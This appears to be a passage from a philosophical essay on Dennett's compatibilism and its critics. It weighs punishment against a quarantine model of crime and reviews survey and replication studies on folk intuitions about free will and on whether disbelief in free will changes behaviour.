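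Dennett would have done better to concede this and say that it doesn't matter. In one of his examples, a tennis player beats a stronger opponent who has tripped over a turtle on the court. We call that win lucky in a way that a champion's win is not. The champion was lucky to have long arms and a good coach, but she still had the skill to control the ball on the day. This doesn't refute Levy, who can say that even the champion does not deserve her prize in the basic sense. But that reply relies on much the same idea as the Basic Argument, that people would have to be responsible for what made them as they are.

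Waller compares Ann and Barbara to raise a different worry, about fairness between two people. Barbara thinks for longer and keeps a promise, while Ann thinks briefly and breaks hers. Both are on what Waller calls Dennett's "plateau", where people are competent enough to count as responsible, so Dennett ignores any smaller differences between them. Waller thinks these differences may explain why only Barbara did the right thing, and that ignoring them is unfair.

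Dennett defended the plateau with examples of useful sharp cutoffs. In baseball, a 350-foot hit may be a home run when a 348-foot hit is not. Most American states have a minimum driving age, even though some fifteen-year-olds would drive better than some adults. He thought these rules were fair even though the cutoffs are partly arbitrary.

A sharp cutoff is easier to accept when little is at stake. A sensible fifteen-year-old has to wait a year to drive, but someone just above the line for criminal responsibility may spend ten years in prison while someone just below it stays free. Dennett said in 2017 that every condition for membership of the Moral Agents Club admits of degrees. If so, he didn't need to treat everyone on the plateau alike. A court can hold two people responsible for the same crime and still give a shorter sentence to the one who found it harder to obey the law, as courts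 often do for the young.

### Quarantine or punishment for the embezzler

None of these considerations helps Ruth much, since she had a good start and plenty of self-control, so she is a good test of Caruso's alternative to punishment, the *public health–quarantine model*. People who carry a dangerous virus are not to blame for it, but the state may isolate them to protect others, as long as it restricts them no more than necessary. Caruso thinks the state may detain dangerous criminals for the same reason and within the same limits. He thinks most of the effort should go into preventing crime by dealing with causes such as poverty, bad housing and exposure to violence.

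Maarten Boudry, a philosopher who reviewed *Just Deserts*, explains that Caruso rejects punishment even as a deterrent. If detaining dangerous people happens to discourage others, Caruso welcomes this as a side effect.

For Ruth, this would probably mean no detention. Once she can no longer handle other people's money, she threatens nobody. The state could ban her from bookkeeping and return whatever is left of the money to the hospice. It would also investigate why one person could move so much money unnoticed for three years, and would require better audits. Stuart Jeffries, reviewing Caruso and Dennett's book in *Philosophy Now*, sums up Dennett's objection by asking what the point of quarantining an embezzler would be.

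In the book that Dennett reviewed, Waller had raised the similar case of Bernard Madoff, the American financier who defrauded thousands of investors of billions of dollars. Waller admitted it was hard to say what to do with him. Dennett asked whether Madoff would at least lose his fortune and his right to work in finance. If so, he argued, we would be treating Madoff in a way that we couldn't justify treating someone whose honest mistake had cost investors as much. Dennett called this punishment, since we would be doing it because Madoff was guilty.

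A sceptic can answer most of this. Taking back stolen money is restitution, which doesn't require anyone to deserve suffering. Banning Madoff from finance protects investors, and it might be sensible to ban a hopelessly careless adviser too. But these answers leave out deterrence. If an embezzler who is caught only has to return what she hasn't spent and change jobs, embezzling is worth the risk for anyone who thinks they probably won't be caught. Caruso welcomes deterrence as a side effect of restraining offenders, but that effect would be very small here because Ruth needs so little restraining.

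Dennett made the same point about systems that avoid blame. Waller admired air traffic control and some hospitals, where staff report more mistakes if they know that nobody will punish them. Dennett agreed that this works well for mistakes, but thought it works only because people who abuse the system can still be punished. A bookkeeper who enters a wrong figure can safely report it to a manager who wants to improve the system, but Ruth did not want to report anything.

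Enforcing quarantine is less of a problem for Caruso than Dennett supposed. Dennett thought that any quarantine must rely on threatening to punish those who break it, but Boudry sides with Caruso. When a tiger escapes from a zoo, the keepers build a higher fence rather than punish the tiger. The state could likewise put a person who kept breaking quarantine under tighter security, without meaning to make him suffer.

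The two models also set different limits on what the state may do. Under Dennett's, Ruth would serve a fixed sentence in proportion to what she did and then regain her rights. Under Caruso's, the length of any detention depends on how dangerous the person still is. This would be good for Ruth but could be bad for a persistent burglar whom nobody manages to reform. Dennett thought few people would choose an indefinite quarantine over a fixed punishment, and pointed out that judging whether someone has truly changed is at least as hard as judging what they deserve. Caruso's requirement to use the least restrictive measures helps, but the burglar still wouldn't know when he would be released.

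Boudry raises a related problem for Caruso's rule that the state may detain people only after they have committed a crime. Boudry compares Walter, a peaceful man who killed his wife's lover in a rage and immediately felt remorse, with Donald, a sadist who hasn't killed anyone yet but is waiting for his chance. If the only purpose of detention is to protect the public, Donald seems the better candidate. After all, health officials quarantine people who *might* be infected. Caruso can reply that nobody can reliably identify people like Donald, and that a state with the power to try would be dangerous. This is a good reason for his rule, but it justifies protecting innocent people by appealing to how institutions work, as Dennett's theory does.

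Despite their disagreements, Dennett and Waller wanted to change American prisons in much the same direction. Dennett called for far shorter sentences, an end to most imprisonment, better protection of prisoners' rights and more help for people returning to society. He thought the treatment of white-collar criminals such as Martha Stewart, the television host who spent five months in a minimum-security prison, was a pretty good model for everybody. Waller said he would be very happy to live to see such a system.

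Caruso and Dennett disagree about how to achieve reform. Caruso thinks that belief in desert leads courts to look only at the offender's state of mind at the moment of the crime, and leads voters to ignore what produced it. Dennett thought that calling for the abolition of blame distracts people from reforms they might support.

### Has neuroscience made courts less retributive?

Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen predicted in 2004 that brain science would gradually turn people against retribution. In "For the Law, Neuroscience Changes Nothing and Everything", they pointed out that courts judge a defendant's responsibility by whether she was rational enough, not by whether her choice had causes, and that neuroscience gives courts no reason to change this test. But they thought the public supports retribution because it imagines a mind that is independent of physical causes. They expected people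 to give up this picture as scientists showed in increasing detail how brains produce crimes, and to come to see punishment only as a way of preventing harm.

Greene and Cohen illustrated the conflict with "Mr Puppet", a murderer whose genes and upbringing a team of scientists had planned so that he would turn out as he did. He is rational, so the law would convict him, but they expected readers to feel that he was a victim too. He is in much the same position as Mele's Ernie.

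Experiments on the general public give the prediction some support. Caruso and Morris (2016), in *Compatibilism and Retributivist Desert Moral Responsibility*, describe four studies by Azim Shariff and colleagues. In the first, 244 Americans answered questions about free will and the purposes of punishment. Those who believed more strongly in free will supported retribution more, but were no more supportive of punishment for its good effects.

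In the second study, some people read a passage by the biologist Francis Crick that rejected free will, while others read something unrelated. They acted as jurors in the case of a man who had beaten another man to death. The man would first complete a two-year treatment that was almost certain to stop him from reoffending, and both sides agreed that further detention would not deter anyone else. Those who had read the unrelated passage still gave him about ten more years in prison, compared with about five from those who had read Crick. In the other two studies, people also became less retributive after reading popular articles about neuroscience or taking an introductory course in it.

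The respondents gave a ten-year sentence to a man who was no longer dangerous, which suggests that Caruso is right about how common retributive feelings are. But they were not judges, and their answers did not send anyone to prison.

Lisa Aspinwall, Teneille Brown and James Tabery tested 181 American state trial judges in 2012. Each judge read about an imaginary offender, diagnosed as a psychopath, who had committed a violent assault. Some judges also read expert testimony about genetic and neural causes of psychopathy. These judges gave an average sentence of 12.83 years, compared with 13.93 for the rest. About 48 per cent of them mentioned mitigating factors, compared with about 30 per cent of the rest.

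The reduction of about a year is a real effect, but it falls far short of abandoning retribution. The testimony also concerned a specific abnormality that might weaken a person's self-control, which a compatibilist can count as a mitigating factor. So the experiment doesn't show that the judges reduced sentences because they thought every act has causes in the brain.

German judges reacted differently to a similar case. In 2015, Johannes Fuss and colleagues found that testimony about genes and the brain led judges to consider the offender less responsible but did not shorten the average prison sentence they gave. It also led more judges to order him detained in a psychiatric hospital, which can last longer than a prison term. A defendant may therefore have little reason to welcome a move from blame to treatment, as Dennett had warned.

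The closest to a direct test of Greene and Cohen's prediction is a 2021 experiment in which Oliver Genschow and colleagues had professional judges read texts arguing against free will. The judges' belief in free will fell, but their recommended sentences did not. With only 87 judges, the study could have missed a small effect, but it found nothing like the halving of recommended sentences among Shariff's volunteers.

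Deborah Denno examined 800 American criminal cases from 1992 to 2012 that involved neuroscientific evidence. Lawyers mostly used it to argue for a lighter sentence because something was wrong with a particular defendant's brain. Courts have thus fitted neuroscience into the old practice of excusing people whose abilities are damaged. Greene and Cohen predicted a slow change in public attitudes, which may still come, but so far judges have behaved more as Dennett would have expected.

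### Do Dennett and Caruso really disagree?

Caruso and Morris object that Dennett differs from free will sceptics only in vocabulary. Neither side thinks anyone deserves to suffer for its own sake, and many sceptics join Dennett in accepting some penalties because of their good effects. Pereboom also finds the two men very close on the basic questions about free will.

Some of the dispute is about words. Waller distinguishes moral responsibility from *take-charge responsibility*, which people have when they run their own lives or take on a task. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a woman who takes responsibility for organising a conference is not to blame if a snowstorm ruins it, even though she was in charge. Waller accused Dennett of confusing the two kinds. Dennett answered that he was proposing take-charge responsibility, for adults in a free society, as a replacement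 for the kind that Waller wanted to abolish. They then disagreed mainly about whether the replacement should keep the old name and whether it could justify punishment.

Dennett and Caruso disagree substantively about punishment. Dennett asked Caruso to imagine a pill that removes all criminal tendencies and has no side effects. Caruso accepted that once a murderer had taken it, society would have no reason to detain him for even a day. Dennett replied that the laws of such a society would neither command nor deserve respect, because everyone would know that they could commit one murder and face no consequence except having to take the pill.

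On the last day of the world, neither Dennett nor Caruso would punish the murderer, because there would be no practice left for his punishment to support. They disagree about the pill case because society continues in it. Dennett would deliberately make an offender who was no longer dangerous worse off, to uphold rules that everyone else relies on, and Caruso would not.

No pill like this exists for murderers, but a ban on handling money has almost the same effect on Ruth, making her harmless at once. Dennett would still punish her. His case is stronger than Caruso's here, because the hospice and everyone else who trusts a bookkeeper need dishonest people to expect a worse penalty than losing a job. But his case depends on what deters people. If better audits and a ban prevented as much embezzlement as prison does, and people trusted one another just as much, Dennett would have no good reason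 to imprison her.

A sceptic who accepts deterrence could agree with all of this and give Ruth the same sentence Dennett would, for the same reasons. The two would then disagree only about whether to tell her she deserved it.

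## Is Dennett's free will what people mean by the words, and does the belief matter?

A free will sceptic may agree with Dennett about Ruth's sentence but still object when he says that she stole of her own free will. Sam Harris and the biologist Jerry Coyne both objected that most people use "free will" to mean a power to choose differently with the whole universe, brain included, in exactly the same state. Dennett thought nobody needs such a power, and he used the term to mean self-control and responsiveness to reasons. Harris (2012), in *Free Will and “Free Will”*, wrote that Dennett had "simply changed the subject".

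### Sunsets and Atlantis

In his 2014 review of Harris's book, Dennett replied that people often keep a word after correcting a false belief about the thing it names. Most people once believed that the sun went round the earth. When they learned that it doesn't, they did not conclude that there was no sun or that sunsets were illusions. Most people are also badly wrong about what colours are, yet colours are real even though atoms have none. Psychologists who study memory or attention use cleaned-up versions of everyday ideas, and Dennett thought compatibilists were doing the same for free will, which he called "sympathetic reconstruction". He also called Harris "a compatibilist in everything but name", because Harris accepted the distinction between voluntary and involuntary acts and thought it wise to hold people responsible when this does some good.

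Harris (2014), in *The Marionette's Lament*, answered that free will is an illusion like the sun's journey round the earth, although the sun itself is real. He had never denied that people think, plan and make efforts. He imagined a world in which nearly everyone believes in Atlantis, and some philosophers reassure them that it exists because it is Sicily. Sicily may match many of the old stories, but people loved the idea of Atlantis largely because they thought an advanced civilisation had vanished under the sea, which isn't true of Sicily.

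Harris also thinks colour is the wrong comparison. People see sharply only near the centre of their gaze, their eyes keep jumping from point to point, and each eye has a blind spot, yet most people feel that they see everything in front of them clearly and all at once. Colours still look the same to someone who pays close attention, but the impression of seamless vision breaks down, and Harris thinks the feeling of free will does too. We could redefine "seamless vision" to fit what eyes do, but if believing that vision is seamless led drivers to run people over, a new definition wouldn't be enough. He thinks belief in free will also does damage, because it makes hatred and revenge seem justified.

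Whether free will is more like the sun, which exists though people once misunderstood it, or Atlantis, which doesn't exist, depends on how many uses of the words still make sense once the false beliefs are corrected. Dennett's account is enough for a registrar who asks whether a bride is marrying of her own free will, because the registrar wants to know whether anyone has threatened or deceived her. But it leaves out something a preacher needs in order to say that sinners go to hell of their own free will. Dennett recognised this double use in remarks quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *Is Dennett rethinking free will?* (2014). People have long assumed both that free will matters morally and that a determined choice isn't free, and he thought these assumptions were nearly inconsistent. For many years he had based his definition of free will on the first.

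Harris revised some everyday words too. He wrote that thoughts arise "unauthored", yet his book names him as its author. Dennett pointed out that if Harris can be the author of a book without being the ultimate source of its thoughts, then we can correct a false belief about authors and still say that authors exist. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks such revisions are always a trick, but it doesn't show that "free will" is as easy to revise as "author", since few people think an author must be free from causes.

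### Giving up the words

In the same 2014 remarks, Dennett said that scientists at a workshop had suggested he leave the term "free will" to the libertarians and ask instead whether science threatens "moral competence", the abilities that make it fair to praise or blame someone. He wrote that he was "beginning to appreciate the benefits of discarding the term", though he expected that avoiding misunderstanding would take a lot of work. Coyne, who had been at the workshop, thought Dennett might be relenting. But Dennett was reconsidering only the word, and he still defended "free will" by name in his later debate with Caruso.

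Manuel Vargas avoids the charge of changing the subject by openly proposing to revise the ordinary concept of responsibility. His position, *revisionism*, separates what people now believe about responsibility from what they ought to believe. He thinks the ordinary concept contains libertarian elements that we should drop, but that we should still praise and blame one another because doing so helps people recognise moral reasons and act on them.

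Pereboom groups Dennett with Vargas because both would keep the language of desert for its good effects. He asks whether "deserved" blame is then anything more than an incentive. He also warns against defining compatibilism too broadly. If it only means that determinism leaves people enough freedom for the valuable purposes free will has traditionally served, Pereboom is a compatibilist, and Harris probably is too. After twenty-five years in the field, Pereboom could not think of a clear example of a philosopher who denies free will in that sense. Such a definition hides the disagreement about desert, the one Pereboom cares about.

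Whether Dennett's theory slightly revises the ordinary idea of free will or replaces it depends on what people already believed. Philosophers on both sides had long claimed that most people shared their view, but hardly anyone had checked.

### What people say about determined wrongdoers

In *Surveying Freedom*, Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2005) put the question to Florida State University students who had not studied free will. In one story, a supercomputer knows all the laws of nature and the current state of everything in the world. Twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, it deduces that he will rob a bank at 6 pm on 26 January 2195, and he does. Of 21 students, 76 per cent said he robbed the bank of his own free will. In another group of 18, 83 per cent said he was to blame. Most students also thought Jeremy acted freely in versions where he saved a child or went jogging.

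The answers were less uniform when the researchers asked whether Jeremy could have chosen otherwise. About two thirds of one group said he could have chosen not to rob the bank, but only 38 per cent of another said he could have chosen not to save the child. This fits Susan Wolf's view that blame requires the ability to choose otherwise but praise doesn't, though each group had only 21 students.

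Another story resembles the case of the café thief. In a world where genes and environment completely cause everyone's beliefs and values, a selfish family adopts Fred and a kind family adopts his identical twin, Barney. Each later finds a wallet containing $1,000. Fred keeps the money and Barney returns it. Of 34 students, 76 per cent said that both men acted of their own free will, and 60 per cent of a separate group blamed Fred.

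In pilot surveys, Nahmias and colleagues also described a man whose brain someone had manipulated to make him deliberate and act in a certain way. Almost everyone said he was neither free nor responsible. This counts against Pereboom's suggestion that determinism is no better than manipulation, at least as a description of ordinary judgments.

Dennett cited these results against Harris's claim about what most people mean. Harris replied that the students probably hadn't understood determinism. Coyne similarly suggested in *Another paper on folk intuitions about free will* (Why Evolution Is True, 2014) that some of them may have kept believing in libertarian free will despite the story. This doubt is reasonable, since nearly all the students thought the supercomputer story was impossible. Nahmias and colleagues concluded only that most of the students did not see a conflict between determinism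 and free will, which is weaker than saying that they were compatibilists.

Two years later, Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, showed how much people's answers depend on how the question is asked. They described two universes to students at the University of Utah. In Universe A, earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including a man's decision to have French fries for lunch. Universe B is the same except that earlier events do not completely cause human decisions. Over 90 per cent of the students thought our universe was more like B.

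Nichols and Knobe then asked some of the students whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible for their actions, and 86 per cent said no. Other students read about Bill, an inhabitant of Universe A who burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary. Of these, 72 per cent said he was fully responsible. When the experimenters shortened Bill's story to one sentence, 50 per cent still said he could be fully responsible.

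Nichols and Knobe compared a rapist with a tax cheat to find out whether emotion made the difference. In Universe A, a clear majority said the rapist could be fully responsible, but most said the tax cheat could not. In Universe B, most people said both could be. They tentatively concluded that people have an incompatibilist theory of responsibility, and that strong feelings stop people from applying it.

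Nichols and Knobe also considered a view close to P. F. Strawson's, on which people normally recognise responsibility partly through their emotional reactions. The abstract answers might then come from poor theorising, much as someone can speak grammatically but explain grammar badly. The tax cheat is awkward for this view, because tax cheating is an ordinary offence for which people readily blame someone in Universe B. In a final small study, Nichols and Knobe told 19 students about the conflict and asked them to resolve it. Ten kept the abstract principle, and nine kept the verdict that Bill was responsible.

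The pattern extends beyond American students. Sarkissian, Chatterjee and colleagues (2010) put the abstract question to people in the United States, Hong Kong, India and Colombia. In all four places, most said that our universe is not deterministic and that nobody could be responsible in a deterministic universe. In 2019, Ivar Hannikainen and colleagues gave more than 5,000 people in 20 countries a story about a particular wrongdoer. People tended to hold him responsible even if he had no alternative or was not the ultimate source of his act, although being the source mattered less to Asian participants than to others. Nichols (2011) had already observed in *Experimental philosophy and the problem of free will* that people in many cultures reject determinism but give conflicting answers about how it would affect responsibility.

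### Do people think that determinism bypasses their reasons?

Someone who says that nobody in Universe A is responsible may be imagining something worse than determinism. Dylan Murray and Eddy Nahmias asked people what life there would be like, and many agreed that what a person believes, wants or decides there has no effect on what they do. This is called bypassing, and Nahmias points out in 3:16 AM's *Questioning Willusionism* that determinism does not imply it. People who thought bypassing happens in Universe A usually denied that anyone there is responsible, while those who disagreed usually did not. Murray and Nahmias concluded that many apparent incompatibilists are really objecting to bypassing, as compatibilists do.

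Nahmias, in *Folk Fears about Freedom and Responsibility*, had already suggested that people fear mechanistic descriptions of themselves more than they fear determinism. In two stories from this research, scientists discover that every decision made by the inhabitants of another planet is completely caused. Readers were much more willing to hold the inhabitants responsible if the causes were thoughts, desires and plans than if they were chemical reactions in the brain. The two descriptions of the café thief differ in the same way, since one mentions his rent and the other only his neurons.

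Bypassing judgments might also result from incompatibilism, rather than cause people to deny responsibility. Suppose someone thinks that a decision must be undetermined. When she hears that everything in Universe A is completely caused, she will conclude that nobody there really decides anything, and so that decisions there have no effects. She would be an incompatibilist who had understood the story. In some later surveys, many participants denied that people in a deterministic universe make decisions at all, which supports this explanation.

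In *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, Joshua Knobe (2025) thinks researchers should take such answers at face value. People say that a computer's output in a deterministic universe would depend on its data and code, but that a person's actions there would not depend on her beliefs and values. They also think that she could give in to a craving for ice cream but could not resist one. Knobe infers that people are more extreme incompatibilists than most philosophers, because they think determinism would destroy ordinary human agency as well as responsibility. The computer comparison is good evidence that people are not just misreading "completely caused", since a misreading should affect both answers.

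Samuel Murray (not Dylan Murray) offered another explanation in the discussion under Knobe's post. In a study with Thomas Nadelhoffer and Elise Dykhuis, he had found people who agreed both that someone would perform an act no matter what and that there was a slight chance he could have chosen not to, even with everything exactly the same. He suspects that people who have never taken a philosophy class have no concept of determinism. In a paper on the method of these surveys, he argues that people either ignore the determinism in the stories or understand it differently from the researchers. Knobe, who still defended his own reading in 2026, thinks people contradict themselves because they have conflicting intuitions, just as philosophers do. They left open what evidence could decide between their explanations.

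If Knobe is right, Harris was right that many people do not mean by "free will" what Dennett meant. But on this evidence, many of them think determinism rules out free will because they believe a determined person could not act on her beliefs. Harris also thinks this belief is false, since he says reasoning and effort help determine what people do. Dennett could therefore compare it to the belief that the sun goes round the earth, which people gave up without ceasing to believe in the sun. Some people would no doubt still reject responsibility after correcting the mistake, but their objection would then be van Inwagen's or Strawson's.

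### The neurosurgeon's lie

Dennett also feared that telling people they have no free will could harm them, and he illustrated this with a parable. A neurosurgeon implants a device in a man's brain to treat his obsessive-compulsive disorder. Afterwards she tells him that her team will also use it to control all his decisions by radio, and that his sense of free will is now an illusion. This is false, but he believes her. He stops trying to control himself, becomes aggressive and negligent, and ends up in court, where he blames the device. The surgeon admits that what she told him was a joke.

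Dennett thought her lie did much of what she claimed the device could do, because it disabled the man's ability to govern himself. He accused scientists of risking the same harm to the public when they announce that free will is an illusion. In his essay for the Erasmus Prize, quoted in Why Evolution Is True's *The Atlantic denies the existence of free will* (2025), he warned of "profoundly unfortunate consequences" unless someone forcefully rebutted the claim.

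The parable assumes that disbelief in free will causes harm, so it isn't evidence for that claim. The surgeon also tells her patient that other people control him and that his own deliberation makes no difference, which is much worse than telling him that his choices have causes. A careful sceptic like Pereboom makes neither claim. The parable works better as a warning against careless headlines, since the surveys suggest that many people who hear that their choices are determined will take this to mean that their deliberation is bypassed.

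### Does disbelief make people cheat?

In 2008 Kathleen Vohs and Jonathan Schooler published an experiment that seemed to confirm Dennett's fear. Thirty students read either a passage by Francis Crick rejecting free will or a passage that didn't mention free will. They then did twenty arithmetic problems on a computer. The experimenters told them that a fault in the program would make the answer appear on the screen unless they pressed the space bar, and asked them to press it and work honestly. Those who had read the passage rejecting free will let the answer appear on about fourteen problems on average, and the others on about ten. In a second experiment, students marked their own tests and paid themselves a dollar for each correct answer. Those who had read statements denying free will took more money.

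Other psychologists soon reported related effects. In *Measuring and Manipulating Beliefs and Behaviors Associated with Free Will*, Schooler, Nadelhoffer and colleagues mention work in which similar readings made people more aggressive. But Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) report that a project to repeat 100 prominent psychology experiments failed to reproduce the cheating result in 2015, and that other researchers had similar difficulties.

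In four studies, Monroe and colleagues found that challenging people's general belief in free will did not change how they behaved or how much they blamed wrongdoers. Their judgements did change when the researchers varied how much capacity for choice a particular wrongdoer seemed to have. Dennett had recommended judging people by this capacity.

In 2020, Nadelhoffer and colleagues published five more attempts to reproduce the cheating experiments, the largest with 982 people. The attempts were mostly unsuccessful. In 2022, Oliver Genschow and colleagues, including Schooler himself, combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Reading arguments against free will weakened people's belief in it by a little under a third of a standard deviation. After correcting for small samples and for the tendency of journals to publish positive results, they found little evidence that weakening the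 belief affected anything else. Their conclusion also weakens the evidence from Shariff's experiments, in which reading Crick seemed to make people less punitive.

So the claim that disbelief in free will makes people behave worse no longer has good experimental support. The experiments have not refuted it either, because a few minutes of reading barely change what people believe. Dennett's patient, by contrast, was completely convinced for long enough to ruin his life. No experiment has tested what would happen to people who grew up in a society that had given up the idea of responsibility.

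Surveys can look at longer-lasting beliefs, but they have trouble separating cause from effect. Vohs and colleagues found that day labourers who believed more strongly in free will arrived on time more often and got better ratings from their supervisors. Coyne objects that their study did not properly separate this belief from the workers' other traits, and did not correct for the number of relationships it tested. Success may also strengthen the belief, since people whose plans usually work out have good reason to think they control their lives.

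### Is it dishonest to defend free will for its good effects?

The philosopher Stephen Cave cited both the cheating experiment and the study of labourers in a 2016 essay for *The Atlantic*. He accepted that science leaves no room for libertarian free will but worried about what would happen if people stopped believing in it. Drawing on Bruce Waller, he recommended that society cultivate a kind of autonomy people can really have, which includes seeing good options, choosing well among them and sticking to the choice.

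Coyne came across the essay only in December 2025, and replied that rational people can't make themselves believe something because the belief would be good for them. He also repeated an old accusation that Dennett used a "Little People's argument". By this Coyne meant telling ordinary people that they have free will to keep them from behaving badly, as some atheists defend religion to keep other people in order.

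Dennett denied this, and he had a good defence. He argued that scientists who call free will an illusion are wrong, and separately that their mistake is dangerous. Similarly, a doctor can warn that a false rumour about a vaccine will lead to deaths without asking anyone to believe a comforting lie. But Dennett sometimes made it easy to confuse the two arguments. In his review of Harris, he wrote that if nobody is really responsible, the prisons should be emptied and no contract is valid. Harris correctly answered that such worries have no bearing on whether his view is true, and that he had no wish to release dangerous criminals.

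Coyne thought Cave's solution was at least better than Dennett's, but the two seem similar, since the autonomy Cave wants to cultivate is very close to what Dennett called free will worth wanting. Coyne thinks that people are responsible for their acts, that punishment can deter and reform, and that praise encourages good behaviour. He objects only to calling people *morally* responsible, because he thinks this implies they could have acted differently.

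### What is left without the words

David Chalmers has suggested testing whether a dispute is merely verbal by forbidding the disputed words and seeing whether the two sides still disagree. Without the words "free will", Dennett, Harris and Coyne can all say that human choices have physical causes, that planning and argument affect what people do, and that a healthy adult has abilities that a compulsive or deranged person lacks. Harris even accepts that Austin could have holed his putt, in Dennett's sense of "could have". The argument over who may use the words and whether Harris is secretly a compatibilist would disappear.

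They would still disagree about what most people believe and about what happens when someone tells those people they are wrong. Those are questions of fact, and surveys and experiments have given little support to confident claims on either side.

They would also disagree about blame. Suppose the café thief dies the next day, and the wallet's owner later finds out who he was. Harris thinks blaming people makes sense only for its effects on them and on others, so he would have to ask whether her blame could still do any good. Dennett judged the practice of blame by its effects, not each act of blaming, so on his view she could say that the thief knew better and had wronged her, even if saying so would change nothing.
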